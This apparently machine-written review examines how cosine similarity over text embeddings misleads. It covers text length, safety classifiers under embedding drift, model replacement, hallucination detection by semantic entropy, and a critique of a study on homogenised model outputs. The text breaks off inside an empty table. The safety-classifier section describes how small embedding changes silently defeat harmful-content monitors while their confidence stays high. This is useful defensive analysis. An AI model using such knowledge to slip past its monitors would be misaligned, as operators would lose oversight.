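The loss from using a general model was much smaller in a search test on program code. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared embedding models by running 3,000 search queries over 45,773 Python functions. MiniLM, a general model, placed 95.9% of the relevant functions in its top ten results, and CodeSage, which its developers trained on code, placed 99.0%. MiniLM therefore missed about four times as many relevant functions as CodeSage, but still only 4.1% of them. A larger version of CodeSage did only 0.1 percentage points better, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

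A model can do well on this test and still give nearly the same embedding to a function and a buggy version of it.

### The same comments at different lengths

Text length affects the score even when the subject stays the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They then computed the average cosine between different comments at each length. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that isn't trained for sentence similarity, the average rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which is trained for it, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With all-mpnet-base-v2 it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

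Averaging over tokens explains part of this, because it shrinks the tokens' individual parts but not the component they share. If both have length 1 and the individual parts are at right angles to one another, two unrelated texts of n tokens have a cosine of

1 / (1 + 1/n)

This is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 150. The parts of a real text share a subject, so they cancel less. But averaging can't be the only cause, because BGE's scores also rose, and BGE normally doesn't average.

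A longer text also tends to cover more subjects. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding of long-text embeddings mainly to the number of distinct topics in a text and how quickly it moves between them. If that is right, a long text about one thing can keep a distinctive embedding. Liu and Shu's experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of topics, since the first 150 words of a comment may raise points that the first ten do not.

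There is also some evidence against a length effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) correlated each dimension of an embedding with relative text length across 4,410 examples, found no strong correlations, and concluded that length alone is unlikely to change the cosine much. The correlations were centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, but chance would produce a spread of only about 0.015 with 4,410 independent examples, and about 0.1 with 100. So many of the dimensions probably do vary with length, and these weak effects could add up because the cosine sums over all dimensions. The embedding model it used may also be one of those less sensitive to length, like all-mpnet-base-v2.

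Embedding models also have a maximum input length. According to *Embeddings*, a page of Google's developer documentation, Gemini Embedding 2 accepts up to 8,192 tokens and its predecessor 2,048. For PDFs, the service silently cuts off whatever exceeds the limit, so the end of a long PDF may have no effect on its embedding.

### A political finding that came from comment length

Liu had earlier used DeBERTa embeddings to study two political Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. After December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the average cosine among conservative users rose by 0.0081 relative to its earlier downward trend, while the liberal average moved far less. This looked as if conservatives had begun to write more alike. The change from 10 to 150 words in the truncation experiment was eight times as large as this rise.

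The average length of conservative comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then levelled off. Shorter comments lowered the average cosine, which stopped falling when the comments stopped getting shorter. The apparent convergence was the difference between the actual cosine and a projection of its earlier decline.

To measure how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group and month. This placebo preserved only the comments' lengths, yet it reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they then computed the average cosine within each of five length classes and averaged the results, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three embedding models.

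Longer texts created a similar illusion on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. After ChatGPT's release, DeBERTa similarity scores rose for answers on two technical sites, but the answers had also become longer, and the placebo scores rose at least as much as the real ones. The direction of the bias also depends on the embedding model. On these answers, all-mpnet-base-v2 gave lower scores as texts grew to about 40 words, while BGE scores hardly changed with length.

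Subtracting the mean embedding does not solve the problem. After centring, DeBERTa's average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, so very short comments looked alike, as did very long ones. Centring can also reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who had seen an idea from a language model wrote more similar stories than writers without help. The effect held with the original embeddings from all three embedding models, but centring reversed its sign in every case. The assisted stories' embeddings were close to the overall mean, so subtracting it left short vectors that were mostly noise, and cosine ignores vector length.

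Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of similarity, 12 of which compared texts over time. They could not confirm that any of the 12 had adjusted the similarity scores for text length. Differences in length could also distort the scores in a study of entrenchment that compares users' messages from different years.

### Simulated changes to a safety classifier's input

When an embedding model is replaced, the same text gets a different embedding. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied how this might affect safety classifiers, which learn to recognise harmful text from its embedding. These classifiers depend on stable embeddings, as cosine comparisons with a stored reference vector do, although they don't compute cosines themselves.

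The researchers selected 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and took the last token's vector from one of two Qwen language models as each comment's embedding. They scaled the embeddings to length 1 and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries and converts it into a probability. They then left the classifier as it was and altered the embeddings of the test comments in three ways, with a number σ setting the size of the change:

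| Change | How it works | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | Adds a separate random number to every entry | about 31° | about 77° |
| Directional | Adds the same small vector to every embedding | about 1° | about 9° |
| Rotation | Mixes in a randomly rotated copy of the embedding | about 2° | about 14° |

The angles follow from the paper's formulas, applied to embeddings with 896 entries. The researchers then scaled all the embeddings back to length 1.

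Without any change, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Below σ = 0.01, the AUROC fell by less than 5%. Above σ = 0.02, it was close to chance (0.4975 at σ = 0.028).

The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right 56% of the time. This can happen because noise may turn a strongly positive sum into a strongly negative one, and the probability formula gives near certainty for any sum far from zero. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure and would need newly labelled examples to detect it.

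Sahoo and colleagues also report that the instruction-tuned model separated toxic from harmless comments about 20% less well than the base model. But the tuned model has 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't show that tuning caused the difference.

### How realistic the simulation is

Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a change of about one degree, or 2% of the embedding's length. That is correct for the directional change but far too low for Gaussian noise. An embedding of length 1 with 896 entries has a typical entry of about 1/√896 = 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is 60% of a typical entry. In total, the noise has a length of 0.02·√896 = 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees and gives a cosine of about 0.86 between the old and new embeddings of the same comment. It is much less surprising for a classifier to fail after a change this large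 than after a change of one degree.

The collapse under directional change is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds nearly the same amount to every comment's weighted sum. This could push all the comments into one class and ruin the accuracy, but it would barely change their ranking, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Someone should rerun this part of the experiment before relying on it.

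Gaussian noise also differs from a real update because it moves each embedding in its own direction, even when two texts are almost identical. A real update changes the network that produces all the embeddings, so the embeddings of similar texts are likely to move together. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not reflect real updates, and say that the size of the changes in real updates is unknown.

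Tests on real successors are more encouraging. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests from the internal activations of four base models, then applied each probe, without retraining, to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from the same base. On prompts that include harmless requests with alarming words, the probes still beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, though the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly reacting to alarming wording.

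These results are a reason to retest a classifier after every update, but they don't show that a typical update will break it. The models Tsatsos tested share a common ancestor, while an embedding model and a separately trained replacement do not.

### What to recompute after a replacement

Replacing the embedding model can make stored vectors useless, even if the cosines between texts stay the same. Suppose a monitor stores the embedding of its reference text as (1, 0), and a new model rotates every embedding by 90 degrees. The reference text's embedding is now (0, 1), and its cosine with the stored vector is 0, so the monitor would raise an alarm about a text identical to its reference. Re-embedding the reference text with the new model solves this.

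Replacing an embedding model in practice changes the vectors by more than a rotation. Zhao and colleagues looked for the rotation that best maps a new model's embeddings onto the old model's. When bge-base replaced bge-small, a model from the same family, the mismatch left after the best rotation was 61% of the length of the old vectors. When bge-base replaced MiniLM, it was 96%. An index of MiniLM vectors returned only 41% of the relevant passages in the top ten for rotated bge-base queries, compared with 83% for MiniLM queries. A full switch to bge-base returned 88%.

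Vejendla had reported much better results in *Drift-Adapter* (2025), where learned conversions kept 95 to 99% of the new model's recall. The tests covered different models and used different definitions of a correct result. Vejendla used the new model's own nearest neighbours as the right answers, while Zhao and colleagues used passages that people had judged relevant. Zhao and colleagues reached 98% on one pair of code models, but their median was 60%. Even in Vejendla's text tests, comparing new queries with old vectors without conversion lost 28 to 41% of the recall.

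Google calls the embedding spaces of its two Gemini embedding models "incompatible" and tells customers to embed all their existing data again. Both models produce 3,072 numbers by default, so a program that compares a new output with an old reference will return a meaningless cosine without an error message. Google also recommends describing the task in the text sent to the newer model and using the same description throughout. Changing the description therefore calls for new reference vectors, even if the model stays the same.

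The threshold needs to change along with the vectors, because each model has its own range of scores. An operator can set a new one by running the new model on labelled texts like those in actual use. But no threshold will reproduce the old model's decisions exactly, since the two models also differ in which texts they score as similar. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 21.5% of the passages that bge-base ranked in its top ten fell outside MiniLM's top 50.

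Switching embedding models partway through a long-term study can cause a sudden change in the scores that looks like drift in the outputs. To avoid this, the researcher has to embed the texts from every period again with the new model, which requires the original texts. A researcher who kept only the embeddings, perhaps to protect users' privacy, has to keep using the old model or start a new series.

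## Checking whether two answers say the same thing: cosine against entailment

Keeping the embedding model fixed and matching texts by length removes two sources of error, but cosine still doesn't measure whether two texts make the same claim. Programs that look for invented answers, known as hallucinations, commonly ask a language model the same question several times, since a model with no basis for its answer often gives a different one each time. The program must then count "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as one answer and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as another, even though the two full sentences differ by only one word.

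### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. First, the language model answers the question several times, typically ten, with some randomness in its choice of words. A program then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together only if each entails the other. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups,

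H = −Σ p ln p

where p is a group's share of the answers. The original version weights each answer by the probability the language model gave it. Counting all answers equally works about as well, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), and doesn't require access to those probabilities.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the question about Australia's capital:

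| Group | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same city, and ln 10 = 2.30 if no two agreed. A program that only recognised identical wording would also report 2.30 here, although six of the answers agree.

Grouping errors can raise or lower the entropy. If the program splits the six Canberra answers into one group of four full sentences and another of two one-word answers, the entropy rises to 1.28, and the model looks less certain than it is. If it merges all ten answers because their sentences are alike, the entropy falls to 0, and a model that is guessing looks certain. A cosine threshold is prone to the second error, which is worse for safety because it hides the disagreement between answers.

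Kuhn and colleagues checked whether one answer entails another with an entailment model, a network that processes two texts together and classifies their relation as entailment, contradiction or neither. They used a version of DeBERTa trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Canberra" on its own is not a claim. To save time, the program compares a new answer only with the first member of each existing group. If the groups in the example appear in the order shown, that takes 12 comparisons, each in both directions, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that classification errors can break this rule, so the groups may depend on the order of the answers.

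### The case for entailment and the early results

The main argument for entailment is that two answers mean the same thing, in the strict sense, when each entails the other, and entailment models are trained to recognise entailment. Kuhn and colleagues mention embedding similarity as one of the older ways to identify paraphrases, and note that the leading methods by then used BERT-based models to classify sentences as a pair. Such a model can compare "Canberra" with "Sydney" directly, while an embedding model has to compress each sentence before comparing them.

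To check the entailment model, the researchers labelled 300 samples from each of two datasets by hand. The model agreed with their labels on 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from CoQA, whose questions are about a given passage. When the researchers made the generated answers so random that many were nonsensical, the model's accuracy fell to 61%.

They then tested whether entropy predicts errors, using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. With a language model of 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for an entropy based on wording alone. The model's answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings for trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. Counting the meanings alone gave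 an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA.

Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature*, using full-sentence answers and GPT-3.5 as the judge of entailment. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy based on wording averaged 0.691. The test used language models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now several generations old.

The *Nature* paper limits its claim to confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes correctly name the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes name G12D, which differs by one letter. Ten identical false answers have an entropy of 0. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024). *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*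 (Liew, Tan and Anwar, 2026) calls such errors "stubborn hallucinations". Its method looks for them by adding noise to the model's input and measuring how sensitive the model's internal gradients are, and the paper reports better detection than with entropy. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

Ten answers are also often too few to measure the variation accurately. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that semantic entropy from small samples is too low on average, because some possible meanings never appear. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. One of their formulas multiplies the number of meanings seen by n/(n − f), where n is the number of answers and f is the number of meanings seen only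 once. For the ten answers about Australia, it gives 3 · 10/9, or about 3.3 meanings. A correction based on this idea gave more accurate entropies for all five models and four datasets. Two estimates of the number of meanings also detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

### Entailment and cosine on the same answers

Later comparisons have been less favourable to entailment models. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, first tested each method on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to expose a suspected weakness. They changed only the key fact in correct answers, and a general embedding model still gave the original and altered versions an average cosine of 0.91. The entailment model scored matching answers too low, averaging only 0.29 for pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and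 a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital.

These scores can't rank the two methods, because each comes from a different kind of pair. A fairer comparison comes from the researchers' main experiment, where every method had to predict errors from the same 20 answers per question. It covered six language models, three of which also process images, and each answered questions from three datasets:

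| How two answers are compared | How the comparisons are combined | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment model, yes or no in both directions | Entropy over groups | 0.610 |
| Entailment model, probabilities | Kernel entropy | 0.677–0.682 |
| Cosine from a general embedding model | Spectral entropy | 0.679 |
| Cosine from a specially trained model | Entropy over groups | 0.726 |
| Cosine from a specially trained model | Spectral entropy | 0.759 |

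Kernel and spectral entropy use all the pairwise scores to measure how spread out the answers are, without sorting them into groups. With these methods, entailment probabilities and ordinary cosines did about equally well. The low score in the first row is therefore probably due largely to the strict yes-or-no grouping. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" are answers to the same question, the full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so strict grouping separates them. Farquhar and colleagues report this error for a question about the launch of a television service.

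The specially trained model is an embedding model, and its score is an ordinary cosine. To make the training data, Hoche and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question several times, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong. Two correct answers to a question counted as a match, and a correct and a wrong one as a non-match. The loss is the kind Ghafouri and colleagues used to separate arguments for and against a claim, with a margin of 0.2 and cosine similarity in place of distance. The wrong answers make good hard negatives because they usually share the topic and much of the wording of the correct ones. The model receives the question with each answer, and leaving the question out lowered the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742.

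With suitable training, cosine predicted errors better than a standard entailment model did, so the cosine formula was not what held the general embedding model back. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for questions like "Name a river in France". The method would need new training examples to compare opinions, which have no answer key.

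Two other tests found weaknesses in small entailment models. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy based on entailment was the strongest of many signals of hallucination, but its AUROC alone was only 0.595. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared entailment with exact matching of short answers after standardising their spelling. Switching to entailment lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In an audit of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The effect probably depends on answer length, because short answers leave little room for paraphrase, so exact matching misses fewer equivalent answers than it would with full sentences.

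### False answers that stay close to their source

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the language model documents to answer from. A detector can then compare an answer with the documents instead of with other answers. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), embedding-based detectors rely on the assumption that a faithful answer's embedding is close to those of its sources.

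Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested this assumption with a score that averages three measures. The first is one minus the highest cosine between the answer and any document. The second uses an entailment model to check whether the documents support each sentence of the answer, and the third is the share of words in the answer with no similar word in the documents. A higher score means the answer is more suspicious.

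Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to achieve a chosen detection rate. To detect 95% of hallucinations, it computes the scores of known hallucinations, sorts them and picks the one about 5% of the way up from the lowest. With 595 examples, that is the 30th lowest. If new hallucinations resemble the examples, about 95% of them will score at least that high. The method guarantees nothing about faithful answers, so Sinha measured how many of those the detector wrongly flagged:

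| Dataset | Source of the false answers | Hallucinations detected | Faithful answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models, including GPT-4 | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The detector perfectly separated swapped answers from faithful ones, but on HaluEval it flagged every faithful answer. Cosine alone gave the same result with embeddings from either bge-base-en-v1.5 or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. This is slightly worse than chance, since flagging 95% of all answers at random would flag 95% of the faithful ones. Lowering the target didn't help, as Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of faithful answers at a detection rate of 67%. Many of the false answers must therefore have been closer to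 the source than typical true ones.

A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose every word has a fixed vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors. The source is a sentence of ten different words, including the year a bridge opened. A false answer repeats the sentence with the wrong year, so it shares nine of the ten words and has a cosine of 0.9 with the source. A true answer that gives only the year shares one word and has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32.

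Real embedding models don't treat words independently, but their training does little to correct the problem. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues from the contrastive training objective that the angle between embeddings can't separate a factual error from a correct answer with the same vocabulary and sentence frame. Marín expects embeddings to work better when the answer ignores the source or invents material outside the range of plausible answers. For invented material, a method based on the direction of the embedding outperformed an entailment model on expert-labelled errors.

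Sinha draws a similar distinction between GPT-3's obvious inventions and ChatGPT's subtler errors, and predicts that hallucinations will become harder to detect as models improve. The evidence for this prediction is weak. The 50% for WikiBio is based on very few faithful texts, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors. Sinha also reports that the scores on WikiBio showed the opposite pattern to those on HaluEval, but the published averages are higher for hallucinations in both datasets. The language models that produced the errors all date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment can't show how current models behave.

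Used alone on HaluEval, Sinha's entailment score also flagged 100% of the faithful answers. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57% of them while detecting 93% of the hallucinations. Sinha then asked a language model to judge whether each answer was faithful to its document, and this judge flagged only 7% of the faithful answers. The paper credits this result to "GPT-4", but the judge was the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and an appendix gives the figure as 11%. The judge also missed a third of the hallucinations. Even so, it separated faithful answers from hallucinations much better than cosine did.

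### What the replacements cost

Entailment models work best on texts like those they were trained on, which are mostly short, complete sentences written by people. When Hoche and colleagues compared a full-sentence answer with the bare name from the answer key, the entailment model gave an average score of only 0.27, although both were correct. Long texts create a different problem because they contain many claims. Two biographies of the same person may give the same birthplace but different careers, so neither "same" nor "different" describes the pair.

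Splitting the text into single claims helps with this. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model extract 150 claims from 21 biographies and write questions that each claim would answer, then computed the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. They also relaxed the entailment rule to count two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can share a group. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun and Semmar (2026) check each claim against passages of the source and flag the whole answer if their method finds with high confidence that the source contradicts any claim. Their method beat comparable embedding-based and language-model methods on three of four benchmarks. It also shows the user which claim failed and which passage it conflicts with, which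 a single cosine can't do.

Entailment models are also slower, because they have to process texts in pairs, as BERT did before Sentence-BERT. *HEDGE* (2025), which measures uncertainty in answers about images, identifies this as the main overhead of grouping by entailment. Checking every pair of 20 answers in both directions takes 380 runs, compared with 20 for an embedding model. Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for the entailment methods and 0.03 to 0.04 for their embedding model.

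Language-model judges handle differences in form better. *RFCLLM* (2026) checked answers about network protocols against an answer key, using either language-model judges or a cosine threshold of 0.6. The cosine test accepted "Disconnected" as equivalent to "Connected", but rejected a longer wording of "Request token from AS" that an LLM judge accepted. It was too lenient on very short answers and too strict on longer ones. On another task, raising the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8 did not make its results match the judges' results.

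A judge's instructions determine what it measures. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether an answer meant the same as the reference "within the context of the question", and allowed only yes or no. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), a test of language-model judges, has the judges give a score from 0 to 100 based on "underlying semantic concepts and ideas". A sentence and its negation share most of their concepts, so a judge could reasonably give them a high score under the second prompt and answer "no" under the first. Replacing cosine with a judge achieves little if the judge still scores overall similarity.

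*Robusto-2* (2026), a study of answers about driving scenes, avoids some of this ambiguity by having a judge decide first whether two answers are about the same thing, and only then whether they agree. The authors had previously used embedding similarity, but found that it could not distinguish answers to different questions from opposite answers to the same question, because both kinds of pair had low cosines in their data. In other tests, opposite sentences often have high cosines, so neither a low nor a high cosine reliably shows whether two answers disagree.

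Judges also make mistakes that can distort the evaluation. Hoche and colleagues used one language model to label their training answers and another to decide which test answers were correct. If both share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the trained model could score well by reproducing it. Farquhar and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing GPT-4's decisions with human ones. A judge can also fail on the same kinds of pairs as cosine. Language models are less accurate on negated prompts, and GPT-4o gave fairly high similarity scores to programs with altered behaviour.

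Checking simple answers may not require a large judge. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters on whether answers matched a key, and their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. The smaller judge tended to reject unusual rewordings, which would inflate semantic entropy by putting answers with the same meaning into separate groups.

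Sinha paid about $0.02 to judge 200 answers, or $0.10 per thousand. That is cheap for checking each answer against one document. Gal called semantic uncertainty "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, in a University of Oxford announcement. But ten thousand texts form almost 50 million pairs, and comparing them all at the same price per pair would cost about $5,000 each time.

### Where cosine is good enough

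Cosine is still a sensible choice for search, where a program has to find a few relevant passages among millions, and a passage that contradicts the query can still be useful. It also works for catching gross mismatches, such as Sinha's swapped answers, and for sorting texts into broad groups.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) tested the last use on solutions to 60 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers took pairs of solutions from the top and bottom thirds by cosine and had another language model judge whether they used the same approach. Its judgments matched the cosine scores on 83.9% of the pairs. Low-cosine pairs used different approaches 90.6% of the time, and high-cosine pairs used the same approach 77.2% of the time. Almost a quarter of the high-cosine pairs were therefore different, although the paper concludes that the embeddings rarely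 treat different solutions as similar. The test also left out the middle third, where the decisions would have been hardest. This error rate may be acceptable for encouraging variety in training, which is how the paper uses the score, but not for certifying that two answers agree.

A program can also combine the two methods, using cosine to find the texts most likely to match and then an entailment model or a judge to decide whether they make the same claim. If it keeps the 20 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 texts, the judge has at most 200,000 pairs to check, which would cost about $20 at Sinha's price. A paraphrase outside the nearest 20 never reaches the judge, so the number of neighbours has to be large enough for the texts in question. Sinha suggests a similar approach for hallucinations, with embeddings as a first filter and a language model checking the answers they flag. On data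 like HaluEval, that filter would either send nearly every answer to the language model or miss many of the false answers that most closely resemble their source.

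## The Artificial Hivemind study: measuring sameness across model outputs

Checking a factual answer requires judging one pair of texts at a time, but researchers who study the variety of language model outputs usually average the cosine over thousands of pairs. A few misjudged pairs have little effect on the average, but it is hard to interpret without another figure to compare it with. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used such averages to argue that each model repeats itself and that different models give strikingly similar answers, even when a question has many good ones.

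### A hundred prompts and fifty answers from each model

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues kept harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters, classified them with GPT-4o, and were left with about 26,000 that have no single right answer. One asks for a metaphor involving time, and another asks for a short blurb introducing an invented religion.

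The study gave 100 of these prompts to more than 70 language models, collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt, and embedded them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Fifty responses form 50 · 49/2 = 1,225 pairs, and the average cosine over these pairs measures how much a model repeats itself on that prompt. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For responses from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Responses to different prompts, the baseline, scored about 0.1 to 0.2.

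Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct answers.

The paper's main example is the metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the 25 models' responses seemed to form two clusters. Responses in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

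### Why the authors call this a safety risk

Billions of users increasingly depend on language models for creative work, education and decisions. Jiang and colleagues worry that if the models keep giving the same answers, their users may come to think and write alike, and metaphors that dominate in the West may crowd out those of other traditions. The paper cites several experiments on this, including Doshi and Hauser's on story writing.

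Sameness is also a risk in training, because developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Some combine several models in the hope of getting more variety, but this adds little if the models already produce similar outputs. Each generation could then be less varied than the last.

The study measures how similar the models' outputs are, which is only the first step of the argument about people. The argument also requires that these outputs are less varied than what people would otherwise read and write, and that reading them changes how people think. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each item, but they asked people to rate the models' responses, not to answer the prompts themselves. The study also doesn't test for entrenchment, since people can use the same metaphors without holding any belief more firmly.

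### A harder null distribution

In September 2026, a group of critics published a re-evaluation of the study. It covers 43 of the original models and 50 of the original prompts, using responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with the critics. Much of it is about the null distribution, the scores to expect if the models had not converged.

The critics first repeated the original comparison. Pairs of responses to different prompts had a median cosine of about 0.11, and only one pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8. One of these pairs might be the blurb for the invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that, whether humans or models write them, because they share a topic and usually a language and a format. A score of 0.8 looks like overwhelming evidence of convergence against this null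 distribution partly because the comparison doesn't account for those shared features.

A fairer null distribution comes from responses to the same prompt that express different ideas. For example, one response might compare time to a river and another to a thief. The critics identified such pairs in two ways. For 15 prompts, they used the language model Claude Fable 5 to assign each of 100 responses per prompt to one core idea. For all 50 prompts, they used a clustering program to group the embeddings and treated responses from different clusters as expressing different ideas.

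| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model (original study) | – | 81% | 61% |

So most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 comes from answering the same prompt. A pair that scores above 0.8 can easily be a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The second method is partly circular because it uses the embeddings to decide which ideas are different, but the two methods give almost the same median.

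The original same-prompt pairs, in the last row, still exceed 0.8 about twice as often as the different-idea pairs from clustering (61/32 = 1.9) and about three times as often as those from the labels (61/20 = 3.1). The critics accept this as real convergence, though smaller than the original comparison suggested. However, each original pair comes from a single model, sampled with a method intended to increase variety, while most of the different-idea pairs probably come from different models, since each pool mixes 43 of them. Some of the remaining difference could therefore be due to each model's habits of style. These habits hardly affect the similarity of responses to different prompts, where the median cosine is 0.111 for the same model and 0.109 for different models, but their effect on responses to the same prompt is unknown.

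The null distribution also varies greatly from prompt to prompt. With clustering, the typical cosine of different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. A score of 0.8 would indicate strong convergence on the first prompt but would be below the typical score for different ideas on the second. A study that applies one threshold to all its prompts treats these cases the same.

The critics also tested how well cosine identifies pairs that share an idea. The median AUROC across the 15 labelled prompts was 0.727, so on the median prompt, a same-idea pair had a higher cosine than a different-idea pair only about 73% of the time.

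The count of eight models among the 50 most similar responses has no null distribution to compare it with. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, the 50 would be a random draw from the pool of 1,250. Each model would then have a probability of about 0.125 of being missing from the draw, so the expected number of models is 25 · 0.875, or about 22. Eight is closer to 1, the value for complete separation, than to 22. The count for 25 writers with independent ideas is unknown, so we can't tell whether eight is unusually high.

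### What an average hides

Even with a good null distribution, very different sets of answers can have the same average cosine. Suppose that two answers with the same idea have a cosine of 0.9 and two with different ideas have 0.7. Here are three invented pools of 100 answers:

| Pool | Pairs that share an idea | Average cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two ideas, 50 answers each | 49% | 0.80 |
| One idea in 70 answers, 30 answers with an idea of their own | 49% | 0.80 |
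| One idea, reworded so heavily that every pair scores 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |

The three pools contain two ideas, 31 ideas and one idea, but they have the same average. A reader worried about the loss of rare ideas would judge them very differently.

The original plot of the metaphors about time shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the responses that the critics received, these directions account for about 18% of the variance, so a plot of this kind leaves out most of the differences. The critics therefore used three methods to count clusters in more dimensions, both for the original responses and for 750 new ones, 50 from each of 15 mostly newer models.

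| Clustering method | New responses (750) | Original responses (2,150) | Original responses, samples of 750 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| Density-based | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Graph-based | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

The critics conclude that there are many more than two clusters. This seems right for their own responses, but for the original responses the number depends heavily on the method. With equal sample sizes, two of the three methods gave between one and three clusters, and some coarser settings gave exactly two even on the full set. The critics plausibly attribute this to neighbouring clusters merging, but the cluster counts are still fairly weak evidence.

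Labels based on the text alone are more convincing. Claude Fable 5 read all but 15 of the responses, which the critics labelled by hand, and recorded what each response compares time to. A response could have several labels, because some models answered with a list of metaphors.

| Time compared to | New responses | Original responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
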